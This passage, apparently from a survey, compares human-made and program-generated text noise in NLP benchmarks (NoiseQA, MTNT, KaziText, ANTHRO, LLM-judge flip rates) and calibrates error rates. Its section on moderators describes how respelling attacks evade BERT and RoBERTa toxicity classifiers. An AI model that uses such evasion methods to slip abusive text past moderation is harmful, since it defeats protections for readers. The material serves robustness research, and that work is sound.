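In *Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection* (2017), workers who saw examples of word substitutions wrote paraphrases that were more often correct but less varied. Of their paraphrases, 90 per cent were correct, compared with 84 per cent from workers who saw no examples. Their diversity score was 55, compared with 63.

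An annotator who sees "2" for "to" in the instructions will probably write "2" often. Instructions also limit the kinds of noise in the test. Krone's annotators wrote abbreviations because the team's list included them, and each altered request has only one kind of change. A user in a hurry might abbreviate, misspell and drop punctuation in the same message.

Annotators know that they are producing test material. Someone copying text for a benchmark may type more carefully than someone texting a friend, and an annotator who expects the work to be reviewed may prefer changes that reviewers will find realistic.

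### People and programs on the same rewriting task

The cleanest way to compare people with programs is to give both the same texts and the same rules. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) did this for word substitutions in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*. Word substitutions are perturbations but not noise, since the result should still be normal English.

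One study recruited 43 crowd workers to change film reviews so that a RoBERTa classifier would mistake a positive review for a negative one, or the reverse. The workers could replace single words but not add or delete any, and they had to keep the sentiment and grammar intact. After each attempt they saw how the classifier's confidence had changed. The study also ran four published attack programs on the same 170 reviews. New raters then judged the sentiment of the altered reviews.

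| Attacker | Reviews that fooled the classifier | Of those, share that kept their sentiment | Average number of tries on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 48.8% | 58% | 10.9 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 |

People were far more efficient than the programs but worse at keeping the meaning, though they were told to keep it. One worker changed "boggles the mind" to "amazes the mind" and "dullest" to "simplest". Among the reviews that kept their sentiment, raters found the human versions about as natural as the programs'. Workers spent an average of 111 minutes on four reviews, so a large test set made this way would be expensive.

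In *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, a follow-up analysis of the reviews that kept their sentiment, Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022) found that people chose more common replacement words than the programs did. People's replacements were, on average, about 1.8 times rarer than the original words, while the programs' were between 4 and 12 times rarer. Replacing "annoying" with "galling" is an example of a change to a rarer word. People's replacements were also closer in meaning to the originals than those of three of the four programs.

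Crowd workers targeted words that carry sentiment somewhat more often than the programs did. This may help explain why so many of their reviews changed meaning, but the follow-up cannot test that explanation because it excludes those reviews. It also covers only 170 reviews of one kind, and the workers could see the classifier's output. Their changes therefore show what people do when they try to fool a model, not how most users write.

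Human paraphrases are not always more varied than machine-generated ones. Crowd workers had earlier paraphrased three sentences for each of ten requests about personal finance. *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification* (2023) describes repeating the exercise with ChatGPT, using the same sentences. ChatGPT's paraphrases were more diverse than the workers' in both vocabulary and sentence structure. Hiring people to rewrite sentences may therefore not be the best way to get variety for its own sake.

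### Disguising words from moderators

People who post insults online often respell words to get past automatic moderation. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) built ANTHRO, a collection of more than 600,000 human spellings from 18.3 million texts, including tweets, search queries and comments on Reddit, Wikipedia and news sites. They chose sources with plenty of offensive text because they expected more altered words there, although most of the spellings are not abusive.

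Le and colleagues' program finds variants of a word by first grouping words by sound. It keeps the first two letters, drops the vowels from the rest and replaces the remaining consonants with digits that stand for similar sounds. "Dirty" becomes DI630, with 6 for "r", 3 for "t" and a zero to fill the last place. "Dirrrty" gets the same code, and so would a spelling that used a look-alike character. The program then keeps only spellings within a set number of single-character edits of the original. "Dirrrty" is two edits away from "dirty", so the limit of one used in their experiments excludes it.

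The collection contains changes that typo programs rarely make. Writers capitalise part of a word to bring out an insult, as in "democRATs", or put hyphens inside it, as in "de-pres-sion". Le and colleagues generated variants of offensive words with ANTHRO and three rule-based programs, then searched for them in 34 million news comments. They found 55.7 per cent of ANTHRO's variants, but 7.1 per cent of those from TextBugger, a program that imitates human typos. The other two programs swap in accented or look-alike characters, and less than 0.3 per cent of their variants appeared. ANTHRO had an advantage because its spellings come from people's writing, including news comments. Even so, people seem to use few of the rule-based spellings.

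Le and colleagues then attacked BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained to detect toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying. Their program ranks the words in a text by how much they affect the classifier's prediction, then replaces them one at a time with the collected spelling that lowers the classifier's confidence most, stopping when the label changes. Averaged over the six combinations of model and task, the attack worked on 80 per cent of texts with ANTHRO's spellings and 81 per cent with TextBugger's.

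The gap between ANTHRO and TextBugger widened when Le and colleagues put cleaning steps, including a spelling corrector, in front of the classifiers. ANTHRO's success rate fell to 74 per cent and TextBugger's to 66. Le and colleagues think the gap widened because correctors rely on fixed lists of common misspellings or on random letter changes, while human respellings follow no fixed rule. They also report higher average rates, 82.7 per cent for BERT and 90.7 for RoBERTa, for an attack that could use both ANTHRO's and TextBugger's spellings.

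Such an attack searches for the most damaging spelling of each word, which ordinary writers do not do. Le and colleagues also tried random replacement on Perspective, a service that scores the toxicity of comments for publishers. Its score for detecting toxic comments fell from 0.95 to 0.82 when half of each text had human respellings, and to 0.12 under the combined attack. Most of the attack's damage therefore comes from the search for weak points, and reporting only the attack result would greatly exaggerate the effect of the spellings.

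Paid raters compared pairs of attacked comments, one altered by ANTHRO and the other by TextBugger. They judged that ANTHRO's versions kept the meaning better and looked more like human writing. For example, they found ANTHRO's "faiilure" easier to understand than TextBugger's "faioure".

In *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2025) built a dataset of toxic content from respellings that people had written online, and had people verify them. They found that these respellings differ from the algorithm-generated perturbations in earlier datasets, which do not necessarily capture every trait of human respelling.

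The checks make it more likely that a reader can still understand each comment. But in the ANTHRO experiments, a program chooses which word to respell. The altered comments are therefore more like the text into which Belinkov and Bisk inserted human errors than like naturally occurring noise, and they have the same limits as a guide to ordinary use.

### Writing for their own purposes

Found noise already exists in people's writing, but researchers still have to find it and obtain correct answers. Michel and Neubig (2018) did this for translation in *MTNT*, using a multi-step process to select Reddit comments in English, French and Japanese.

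1. They discarded comments that contained a web address, came from a bot or were clearly in another language.
2. In English and French, they kept only comments with at least one word that did not occur in a large collection of clean text.
3. They trained a language model on the clean text and kept comments with a line less probable than 99 per cent of the clean sentences.
4. They removed the most and least unusual of the remaining comments, such as pictures made of characters, and drew 15,000 at random in each language.
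5. Professional translators translated the comments, and Michel and Neubig removed poor translations by hand to leave about 1,000 test sentences for each direction of translation.

The Reddit comments in MTNT are real writing, but the dataset's filters select unusual text. MTNT is therefore noisier than Reddit as a whole and can't be used to estimate how often a translation system would encounter such comments.

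Spelling is the most common kind of noise that Michel and Neubig could count automatically in English and French. The English test comments have 2.18 spelling errors per 100 words, compared with 0.21 in a standard test set of news articles. They also have 0.56 grammar errors, 0.29 emojis and 0.24 swear words per 100 words. The dataset contains many other departures from edited text:

- omitted or repeated words
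- spoken forms such as "wanna"
- internet slang such as "tbh"
- Reddit jargon such as "upvote"
- dialects, including Scottish English and Québécois French
- words from other languages, as in "This is so kawaii"

Informal phrasing can cause translation errors even when every word is correctly spelled, and a program that swaps letters doesn't produce it. The French comment "Moi faire la gueule dans le métro me manque, c'est grave ?" means that the writer misses sulking in the underground and wonders if that is bad. The system that Michel and Neubig tested began its translation "I do not know what is going on in the metro". In English it also used "I do not" too often and "I don't" too rarely, because it had learned from parliamentary proceedings and news commentary. In French it overused the formal word for "your". A typo test would not reveal these errors of style.

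In 2018, the first systems scored 21.8 BLEU from English to French on MTNT and 33.0 on a test set of comments about news articles. Differences in topic and style contribute to that gap, and MTNT has no clean version of the same comments that would isolate the effect of noise. The scores are also long out of date. *Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (Li, Michel and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition on new comments collected in the same way, where the largest improvement over the baseline was 22.33 points. One team's general translation model was more than 10 points ahead of the baseline before any training on Reddit comments, so the 2018 scores partly reflected weak systems.

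The professional translations are noisy too. One English reference reads "REEEEEE bored of the normies on my eiffel", which preserves the tone of the French comment. A system that translated the comment into tidy English would lose BLEU points. Bolding, Liao and colleagues (2023) think a good system should turn noisy input into clean output, so in *Ask Language Model to Clean Your Noisy Translation Data* they had GPT-3.5 rewrite the translations. Their best method gave the model both the original comment and its translation.

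In the French reference translations, this cleaning method reduced spelling and grammar errors from 7.1 to 0.55 per 100 tokens and slang from 2.2 to 0.7. An ordinary grammar checker removed the errors but left nearly all the slang. The method did not work in Japanese, where the measured rate of slang rose slightly. Whether the cleaned references make a better test depends on the purpose of the translation. A reader who only wants to know what a comment means may prefer plain French, but the cleaned version removes the slang and swearing that show how the writer sounded.

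## How much noise is added

For *NoiseQA*, a program added typos to a set of questions, and three people retyped the same questions and made their own mistakes. The program damaged about one word in four and the people about one in thirteen, so the difference between the two scores partly reflects the different amounts of noise. *NoiseQA* reports the error rates alongside the scores, which lets readers roughly estimate how much of the difference comes from the amount of noise alone.

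### The NoiseQA experiment

The 1,190 questions come from SQuAD, a benchmark in which each correct answer is a phrase from a Wikipedia passage. Ravichander and colleagues chose these questions because professional translators had already translated them into ten other languages. They added noise to the questions but not the passages, since a user types or speaks only the question. For each of three interfaces, they built one test set using only programs and another starting from something people had typed, spoken or translated.

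| Interface | Generated set | Human-based set |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | A program gives each word a 25% chance of a neighbouring-key error | Three annotators retype the questions |
| Speech | Google's synthesiser reads the questions and Google's recogniser transcribes them | Three annotators read the questions aloud and the same recogniser transcribes them |
| Translation | Software translates the questions into German and back | Professionals translate the questions, and Google's software translates them back into English |

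The annotators who retyped the questions could not see their own typing, so they could not correct it.

BiDAF (2017), BiDAF-ELMo, BERT and RoBERTa answered the questions. BiDAF-ELMo is BiDAF with word representations added from a pretrained language model. The table shows each system's F1 on the clean questions and how many points it lost on the keyboard and speech sets.

| System | Clean F1 | Program's typos | Retyped | Synthetic voice | Human voices |
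|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 72.0 | 14.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 14.3 |
| BiDAF-ELMo | 75.4 | 11.6 | 2.1 | 5.1 | 12.9 |
| BERT | 84.7 | 11.0 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 17.5 |
| RoBERTa | 84.4 | 7.5 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 10.8 |
| Mean | 79.1 | 11.1 | 2.4 | 5.3 | 13.9 |

On average, the program's typos lowered scores more than four times as much as the annotators' typos, and human voices lowered them more than twice as much as the synthetic voice. The calculation below excludes translation because the translation scores in the main results cover only German questions, and Ravichander and colleagues do not specify a language for their translation error rates.

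### Loss per wrong word

Dividing each mean loss by the word error rate of the set gives a price per error.

| Test set | Character error rate | Word error rate | Mean F1 loss | Loss per point of word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program's typos | 4.1% | 23.9% | 11.1 | 0.46 |
| Retyped | 1.8% | 7.4% | 2.4 | 0.32 |
| Synthetic voice | 4.0% | 16.6% | 5.3 | 0.32 |
| Human voices | 13.0% | 30.7% | 13.9 | 0.45 |

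The loss differs by a factor of nearly six across the four sets, but the loss per percentage point of errors differs by a factor of less than 1.5, so the quantity of noise explains most of the disagreement. If the program had made errors at the annotators' rate of 7.4 per cent, with its own loss of 0.46 points per percentage point, the total loss would have been 3.4 points instead of 11.1, and the gap between the two keyboard sets would have shrunk from 8.7 points to 1.0. If the annotators had made errors at the program's rate, with their own loss of 0.32 points per percentage point, the total loss would have been 7.7 points and the gap 3.4. Quantity therefore accounts for an estimated 60 to 90 per cent of the keyboard gap. The same calculation for speech gives 53 to 74 per cent.

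Even after adjusting for the number of wrong words, all four systems lost more performance to the program's typos than to the retyped questions, and more to human voices than to the synthetic one. This is weak evidence because there are only four test sets, but it suggests that the errors differ in kind as well as in number.

The size of the remaining difference depends on how noise is measured. Ravichander and colleagues also put the share of corrupted words in the retyped set at about 9 per cent, which would lower its loss to 0.27 points per point of noise. Using character error rate changes the result much more. By that measure, a wrong character lowers the score twice as much in the program's typos as in the retyped questions. For speech the order reverses, with a loss of 1.35 points per point of character error rate for the synthetic voice and 1.07 for human voices. The program changes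 one letter per word, whereas a speech recogniser that mishears a person can replace whole words. Word error rate is probably the better measure for these systems, because one wrong letter often breaks a word into unfamiliar tokens.

Calculating the loss per wrong word also assumes that a set with no wrong words would cause no loss. This is not true of speech, because recognisers usually leave out punctuation for both human and synthetic voices. When Ravichander and colleagues removed the punctuation from clean questions, BERT lost 5.1 points. Subtracting that from BERT's speech losses leaves 2.5 points for the synthetic voice and 12.4 for the human ones. Relative to the synthetic voice, human speech then looks even more harmful per wrong word than it does in the table.

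The amount of noise in both generated sets depended on design choices. The 25 per cent keyboard rate was a setting in the program. The speech rate depended on the recogniser, and with ESPnet, an open-source alternative to Google's, it rose to 56.8 per cent for the synthetic voice and 70.1 per cent for the human ones. ESPnet's transcripts of the synthetic voice were therefore almost twice as noisy as Google's transcripts of the human recordings, and a benchmark that compared the two might well have made the generated set look like the harder test.

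The amount of noise people add is not fixed either. Four people read the same 100 questions aloud, and BERT scored 59.8, 67.3, 33.0 and 65.6 on the transcripts. Ravichander and colleagues did not control the recording conditions, so the room or the microphone may explain the low score as much as the speaker does. With only four speakers, one bad recording session could change the average a lot.

### Questions that nobody changed

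Only 51.6 per cent of the retyped questions differed from the original at all, and half of those differed by a single character. The systems received the other 48.4 per cent exactly as before. A test set like this dilutes the effect of its errors:

average loss = share of questions changed × average loss on the changed questions

If the systems gave the same answers to identical questions, the mean loss of 2.4 points on the whole set corresponds to a loss of about 4.6 points on the questions that changed. The loss from changes that the systems don't ignore may be higher, because some questions may differ only in capital letters, which many systems ignore.

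The program left far fewer questions unchanged. At an error rate of 25 per cent, a ten-word question has a 5.6 per cent chance (0.75 to the power of ten) of staying unchanged. The program's loss on changed questions is therefore not much above its overall loss of 11.1 points, and the ratio between the losses on the two keyboard sets falls from more than four to about two and a half when only changed questions are counted. The loss per wrong word stays the same, because counting only the half of the questions that contain errors doubles both the loss and the word error rate, which rises to 14.4 per cent.

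A score drop across a whole test set is easy to confuse with the drop on only the questions that contain errors. BERT, for example, lost 6.1 points to misspellings from Wikipedia on 2,716 questions that all contained an error. It lost 2.8 points on the full retyped set, which includes unchanged questions, so the Wikipedia errors look twice as harmful. On only the retyped questions that changed, it lost about 5.5 points, close to the Wikipedia figure.

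The 6.1-point loss may be too low. It is BERT's clean score on the 1,190 questions minus its score on the 2,716 misspelled ones, which are too numerous to have all come from the smaller set. If they came from SQuAD's full development set, where BERT scored 88.8 on clean text, a fairer estimate of the loss would be about 10 points.

Both kinds of figure are valid. A developer can use the diluted loss to see how much a population of users would lose on average, and the undiluted loss to see the effect on a user who has just made a typo.

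### Where the errors fall

A word error rate counts a damaged "the" and a damaged "Rhineland" equally. Yet BERT lost 11.7 points when Ravichander and colleagues corrupted all the content words (nouns and adjectives) and only 6.7 when they corrupted all the function words (conjunctions, pronouns and articles). It had lost 11.0 points when the ordinary program damaged a quarter of the words at random.

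Errors in content words look more harmful, but the test does not hold the number of errors constant. In "What has a Lama determined to do?", the function words by this definition are "what" and "a", the only content word is "Lama", and the other words are in neither group. Without the share of words in each group, we can't calculate the loss per damaged word. The test does show that two sets with different error rates can do similar harm if the errors are in different words.

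BERT scored 84.7 on the original questions, 67.8 without their function words and 66.0 without their content words. These drops of 16.9 and 18.7 points from deleting the words are much closer than the drops of 6.7 and 11.7 from misspelling them. BERT apparently relied on function words almost as much as content words, but misspelling function words lowered its score less. One possible reason is that there are few function words, so the rest of the sentence usually makes it clear which one the writer meant.

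### KaziText and the case that amount matters most

Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021) objected in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* that researchers had been choosing the amount and type of noise arbitrarily. Their program, KaziText, bases both on texts that people wrote and others corrected, such as essays by language learners. Each correction pairs the original text with its corrected version.

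1. KaziText sorts the corrections into eight classes: missing accents, capitals, spelling, prefixes and suffixes, punctuation, spaces, word order, and a class for other common substitutions, such as "a" for "the".
2. It counts how often each class occurs and how much the error rate varies from one sentence to the next. The resulting probabilities form a profile of one group of writers, such as native Czech students.
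3. To add noise to a clean sentence, it draws an error rate from the profile and then makes errors of each class with the profile's probabilities.
4. To make the text noisier or cleaner, it scales the probabilities towards the intended share of edited words.

A researcher can add Czech learners' errors to 5 per cent of the words in a system's input, and then to 10, 20 and 30 per cent. Náplava and colleagues did this for grammatical analysis, name recognition, Czech-to-English translation, reading comprehension and several classification tasks. They ran each experiment with five random seeds.

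Performance fell roughly in a straight line as the share of edited words rose to 30 per cent, with a slope that varied by task. On text with Czech learners' errors at their usual rate, one program made about 20 times as many mistakes as on clean text when finding each word's dictionary form, and about eight times as many when naming parts of speech, a task that needs less exact spelling.

The slope varied much less between groups of writers. The translation system lost quality at a similar rate on errors by native Czech speakers and by learners, although the two groups make different mixes of mistakes. Learners' errors in English and in Czech also produced similar curves in grammatical analysis. Náplava and colleagues concluded from this that the quantity of errors matters far more than the mix of types. If they are right, dividing losses by error rates, as above for *NoiseQA*, is a reasonable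 way to compare test sets, since the *NoiseQA* rates fall almost entirely within the range they tested.

The experiment supports a narrower claim, because every profile mixes the same eight classes in different proportions. In tasks where each word has its own correct answer, the program could use only the first four classes, since the others add, remove or split words. The comparison of English and Czech learners in grammatical analysis therefore covers only accents, capitals, spelling and word endings. No profile includes speech recognition errors.

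The same paper also includes cases in which one type of error dominates, and in these the type matters a great deal. Removing all accents from informal Czech lowered the translation system's score by about 10 BLEU points. Putting text entirely in lower case lowered F1 for recognising names by more than 30 points in both English and Czech, but by only 9 in German, where ordinary nouns are also capitalised and a capital letter is a weaker sign of a name. The amount of noise predicts the drop in scores well when the texts contain broadly similar mixtures of ordinary writing errors, but poorly when the mixtures are very different.

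Náplava and colleagues also tested translation on 2,223 Czech sentences that users had typed into an online translator. The standard system scored 43.3 BLEU on the original sentences and 50.9 on human-corrected versions. Náplava and colleagues give no error rate for these sentences, so readers cannot tell whether generated errors at the same rate would have lowered the score by the same 7.6 points.

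Systems that Náplava and colleagues trained on noisy text, or equipped with an automatic corrector, did slightly worse than standard systems on clean text but overtook them at low noise levels, at most about 5 per cent of words. A developer who overestimates how many errors users make may therefore accept worse results on clean text without any benefit.

### The setting and the result

Researchers often report the nominal rate, which is the setting they gave their program, rather than the realised rate, which is the share of the text that changed. The two can differ widely, especially in short texts. MulTypo rounds to a whole number of typos, so at a nominal rate of 10 per cent, a four-word question gets none and a seven-word question gets one, a realised rate of 14.3 per cent.

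High settings can also overstate the share of damaged words, because MulTypo's rate sets the number of typos. At 70 per cent, the highest setting Zhao and colleagues used, a ten-word sentence gets seven typos, but some words will probably receive two, leaving fewer than seven words damaged. A second typo in an already unrecognisable word may do little further harm, in which case losses would level off at high settings.

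*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* measures noise by the number of tokens with typos, from one to 16. Sixteen typos affect a larger share of a short question than of a long passage. The experiment tests each model only on questions it answered correctly without typos, so accuracy starts at 100 per cent and can only fall. The drops are therefore not comparable with net losses on a whole benchmark. Larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones.

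The number of errors in a small sample can be erratic, and a higher noise setting can even produce fewer of them. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues, 2025) adds errors to the instruction that asks a model to translate a text, but not to the text itself. One instruction has four words, "Translate this from … to …". At a setting of 0.1, the program that adds spelling errors turned it into "Trranslate ti from … too …", with three words wrong. At 0.4, it produced "Tranzlate dhiss from … to …", with two words wrong.

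Schmidtová and colleagues compared different kinds of error by measuring how far each altered instruction had moved from the original, rather than relying on the settings. They measured this distance once by shared character sequences and once with a small language model that represents a sentence's meaning as a list of numbers. They then grouped the instructions by distance and sampled from each group. Across six models and three language pairs, spelling errors did more harm than the simplified phrasing of learners or the casual style of hurried users. Random letter changes did the most harm on average.

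This is a fairer comparison than one between equal settings, but misspellings also disturb the small language model that calculates the distance in meaning, so some of that distance may reflect the model's trouble with typos. Schmidtová and colleagues also chose the range of settings they call natural, from 0 to 0.4, by hand.

#### Judges of biased text

Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, measured both nominal and realised rates. They studied language models acting as judges, which developers use to score large amounts of text without paying people to read it. Each test item describes two people and asks a question that invites a stereotype. In one, two employees work a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked stamina. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 3,822 answers to such questions. Four judges decided whether each answer favoured the first person,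 the second or neither, and then did the same for noisy versions.

Ryu and colleagues compared each verdict with the same judge's verdict on the clean answer. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that changed. The table shows the results, all with the noise setting at 0.3.

| Noise | Words changed | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.4 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost punctuation and capitals | 16% | 4.3% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
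| Informal spelling | 25% | 10.6% | 4.3% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Typos | 27% | 10.7% | 4.0% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Informal spelling with particles such as "lah" | 29% | 12.0% | 4.5% | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| Informal spelling, typos and lost punctuation | 47% | 12.3% | 6.3% | 2.1% | 1.8% |

The same setting changed between 16 and 47 per cent of words, depending on the program, because each program applies it differently. The typo program applies it to each word of three or more letters, while the punctuation program applies it to each punctuation mark. The informal program drops apostrophes, as in "dont", whatever the setting. The punctuation program also converts text to lower case, but only at settings of 0.3 or higher, so its share of changed words rises from 2 per cent at 0.1 to 16 per cent at 0.3.

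The flips went mainly in one direction. Typos at 0.3 made Llama change 240 verdicts from neutral to favouring one person, and only two the other way. Qwen3-8B's counts were 112 and 20. GPT-5.4's were 30 and 24, a difference chance could easily produce. The 3,822 items come from only 42 questions with different names inserted, so Ryu and colleagues also counted by question for the combined noise. Llama moved towards favouring someone in 41 of the 42, with one tie. They suggest that a judge must take in the whole passage to reach a neutral verdict, but needs only one surviving phrase to favour a side.

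These figures measure consistency. Ryu and colleagues did not check whether the clean verdicts were right, or whether the new ones followed the stereotype. They also did not report how often verdicts flip when the same clean text is judged twice. Hu and colleagues found in their own tests that identical runs can produce different answers, so some of the 1 to 2 per cent for GPT-5.4 and Gemma may not be due to noise.

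Ryu and colleagues argue that the number of different kinds of noise matters more than the amount, because typos at a setting of 0.7 changed 58 per cent of words and the combined noise at 0.3 changed 47 per cent, yet both turned about the same number of neutral verdicts into biased ones. Their measurements of character-level distance are evidence against this. The table pairs the settings at which typos alone and the combined noise changed the characters of the text to a similar extent, and its counts are totals for the four judges.

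| Typos alone: setting | Character distance | Neutral verdicts lost | Combined: setting | Character distance | Neutral verdicts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 413 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 408 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 528 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 530 |
| 1.0 | 0.51 | 637 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 633 |

At equal distances the combination does no more harm than typos alone. The distances are puzzling, because one typo per word should not alter half of the characters. They are therefore useful for comparing conditions within the study but not for comparison with *NoiseQA*. Lost punctuation and capitals are an exception to the pattern, since they reduced the number of neutral verdicts by 230 at a distance of 0.19, while informal spelling reduced it by 433 at 0.17. The amount of noise again accounts for much, but not all, of the difference between noise types.

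### How much noise people make

Ryu and colleagues regard a setting of 0.3 as closest to real user text, citing a study of students' text messages in which roughly a quarter of the words had nonstandard spelling. Their typos and informal spelling changed 25 to 29 per cent of words, which fits that figure. Their combined noise, which they treat as the most realistic condition, changed 47 per cent, well above it. They acknowledge that they did not calibrate the mixture against real writing.

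Several large collections can be used to calibrate the amount of noise. *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) covers 168,960 volunteers who each copied 15 sentences on computer keyboards, and *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (Palin, Feit and colleagues, 2019) covers 37,370 people who did the same on phones and tablets. The *Webis Query Spelling Corpus 2017* (Hagen, Potthast and colleagues, 2017) contains 54,772 web searches with spellings that people checked by hand. The table lists these alongside the texts that Náplava and colleagues used.

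| Writing | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Copying on a computer keyboard | Wrong characters left in the text | 1.2% |
| Copying on a phone or tablet | Wrong characters left in the text | 2.3% |
| Essays by native English-speaking students | Corrected words | 4.7% |
| Essays by native Czech-speaking students | Corrected words | 5.8% |
| Three collections by learners of English | Corrected words | 6.6–11.7% |
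| Czech web discussions | Corrected words | 15.6% |
| Essays by learners of Czech | Corrected words | 22.1% |
| Web searches | Searches with an alternative spelling | 16.7% |

Character error rates must be converted to word error rates before the two can be compared. If errors fall independently on characters and a word has five letters, a character error rate of 1.17 per cent damages 1 − 0.9883⁵ of the words, or 5.7 per cent. The phone rate of 2.34 per cent gives 11.2 per cent. For the retyped *NoiseQA* questions, the same formula gives 8.6 per cent, reasonably close to the word error rate of 7.4 per cent that Ravichander and colleagues measured. Their annotators made errors at a rate between those of the two large typing studies, even though they could not see what they were typing.

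Error rates differ widely between people. On computers, the slowest tenth of typists left errors in 1.78 per cent of characters and the fastest tenth in 0.71 per cent. Nine in ten typists had error rates below 2.66 per cent. If a system's loss rises linearly with the error rate, as in the KaziText experiments, a test at the average rate gives the correct average loss, because the larger losses for careless typists balance the smaller losses for careful ones. If the curve flattens at higher rates, the same test overstates the average loss. Either way, the test does not measure the loss for the typists who make the most errors.

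The typing studies are a limited guide to chat or search because their participants were copying text, came from a typing-test website and were mostly young. The researchers also excluded anyone with more than 25 per cent of characters wrong. Ravichander and colleagues checked a small sample of 150 real questions from Yahoo! Answers. Leaving aside deliberate slang, they found 124 misspellings, of which they judged 31 to be typing slips. That is about one slip for every five questions, whereas their program would make an average of two and a half in a ten-word question.

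The *NoiseQA* program adds errors to 25 per cent of words, which is more than four times the estimated rate for computer keyboards and about twice the rate for phones. This is close to the rate in learners' Czech, but learners make a much wider range of mistakes, not only hitting a neighbouring key. The lowest MulTypo setting that Zhao and colleagues tested, one typo for every ten words, is plausible for phones. The settings of 40 and 70 per cent exceed every rate in the table, so the scores at those settings are stress-test results.

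Many tests also put errors into every item, but few users make errors that often. About one in six searches in the *Webis Query Spelling Corpus 2017* has an alternative spelling. If a search system lost six points on a test with an error in every query, and real misspelled queries were equally difficult, it would lose about one point on average across all queries.

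## Which errors are made

The number of wrong words accounts for most of the gap between program-made and human-made noise in *NoiseQA*. The kinds of errors could account for the rest. People write "definately" because they spell by ear, but a program that replaces letters with those on neighbouring keys never makes that error. Two linked experiments on machine translation, from 2017 and 2019, tested whether such differences matter.

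### Four rules and a list of human errors

Belinkov and Bisk tested systems that translated prepared talks from French, German and Czech into English. They damaged the input with four rules and, separately, with human misspellings from their look-up list. For each method, the table shows the damaged form of the word "noise" and the BLEU score of a French-to-English system on the damaged text. This system reads each word as letters, using filters that respond to short letter sequences.

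| Damage | "noise" becomes | French words affected | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | noise | None | 42.54 |
| Swap two inner letters | nosie | Four letters or more | 10.52 |
| Scramble the inner letters | nisoe | Four letters or more | 9.71 |
| Scramble all the letters | iones | All | 1.71 |
| Neighbouring key | noide | All | 8.26 |
| Human errors | Varies by word | 41% | 17.42 |

Human errors lowered the system's score by 25.1 points and keyboard errors lowered it by 34.3. Scores were also higher with human errors than with keyboard errors in the other six combinations of language and system that Belinkov and Bisk tried. However, the keyboard rule damaged every word, while the look-up table of human errors had an error for only 41 per cent of them, so these results do not show that human errors are milder.

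Dividing each loss by the share of words affected gives 0.61 points per percentage point for the human errors and 0.34 for the keyboard errors, which makes the human errors look nearly twice as harmful. That correction probably goes too far, since a score that has already lost most of its value can't fall much further. If losses grow more slowly as errors accumulate, keyboard errors in 41 per cent of the words would lower the score by somewhere between 14.1 points (41 per cent of 34.3) and the full 34.3. The loss from human errors lies in the middle of that range, so these scores don't show which kind of error is more harmful.

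The human errors also affected different words. In German, the table covered 40 per cent of all words but only 25 per cent of those longer than four letters, so the errors were more common in short words.

### Training on one kind of error

Belinkov and Bisk then retrained the French system on each kind of error separately and on mixtures, and tested every version on every kind of error. The table gives BLEU scores for six of these versions.

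| Errors in training | Clean test | Scrambled | Neighbouring key | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.54 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| Scrambling of all letters | 39.53 | 39.73 | 3.11 | 16.63 |
| Neighbouring key | 38.49 | 1.08 | 38.88 | 16.86 |
| Scrambling and neighbouring key | 39.23 | 39.13 | 38.22 | 18.71 |
| Human errors | 28.77 | 1.03 | 6.61 | 36.00 |
| All three | 36.97 | 36.64 | 35.25 | 31.77 |

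A system trained on keyboard errors handled them almost as well as clean text, but did slightly worse on human errors than a system trained without any errors. Training on scrambling and keyboard errors together raised the human-error score by only 1.3 points. Training on human errors raised it by 18.6 points, but lowered the score on keyboard errors, and on clean text by nearly 14 points. German and Czech followed the same pattern. German scored 15.59 on human errors after training on scrambling and keyboard errors, and 34.59 after training on human errors.

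The amount of noise cannot explain these differences. Every score in a column comes from the same test text, and the keyboard rule put more errors into the training text than the human list did.

Part of the advantage of training on human errors probably comes from testing on the same errors. Belinkov and Bisk used one list for both, with an average of 2.7 errors per French word, so a system trained on 235,000 sentences would have seen most of the test misspellings before. They acknowledge the overlap in a footnote. They also counted the test words that were new to each system, and found about as many with human errors as with clean text, but more with every rule. The system could therefore have learned many of the misspellings as ordinary vocabulary. The score of 36.00 shows that a system can learn a particular list of human errors, which is easier than learning to cope with new ones. Training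 on half of the list and testing on the other half would show how well the system copes with new errors.

The kinds of errors people make are a second reason why training on the rules helped so little. Belinkov and Bisk classified about 40 of the German errors by hand. About 34 per cent were spellings that sound the same as the correct word, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem" or "Tud" for "Tut". Another 32 per cent were missing letters, as in "erfaren" for "erfahren". The rest included wrong verb forms, extra letters and swapped keys. With so small a sample, each percentage could easily be off by 15 points, and the two main groups overlap, since the "h" missing from "erfaren" is silent. But all four rules keep a word the same length, so none of them can produce "erfaren" or "Trozdem".

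Spelling correction recovered only a small part of the translation quality lost to human errors. Google Translate scored 43.3 on clean French, 16.7 on French with human errors, and 21.4 after Belinkov and Bisk ran the noisy text through Google's spelling corrector and accepted its top suggestions. In Czech the corrector lowered the score slightly, because it often offered a long list of possible word endings.

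### Errors that change a word's length

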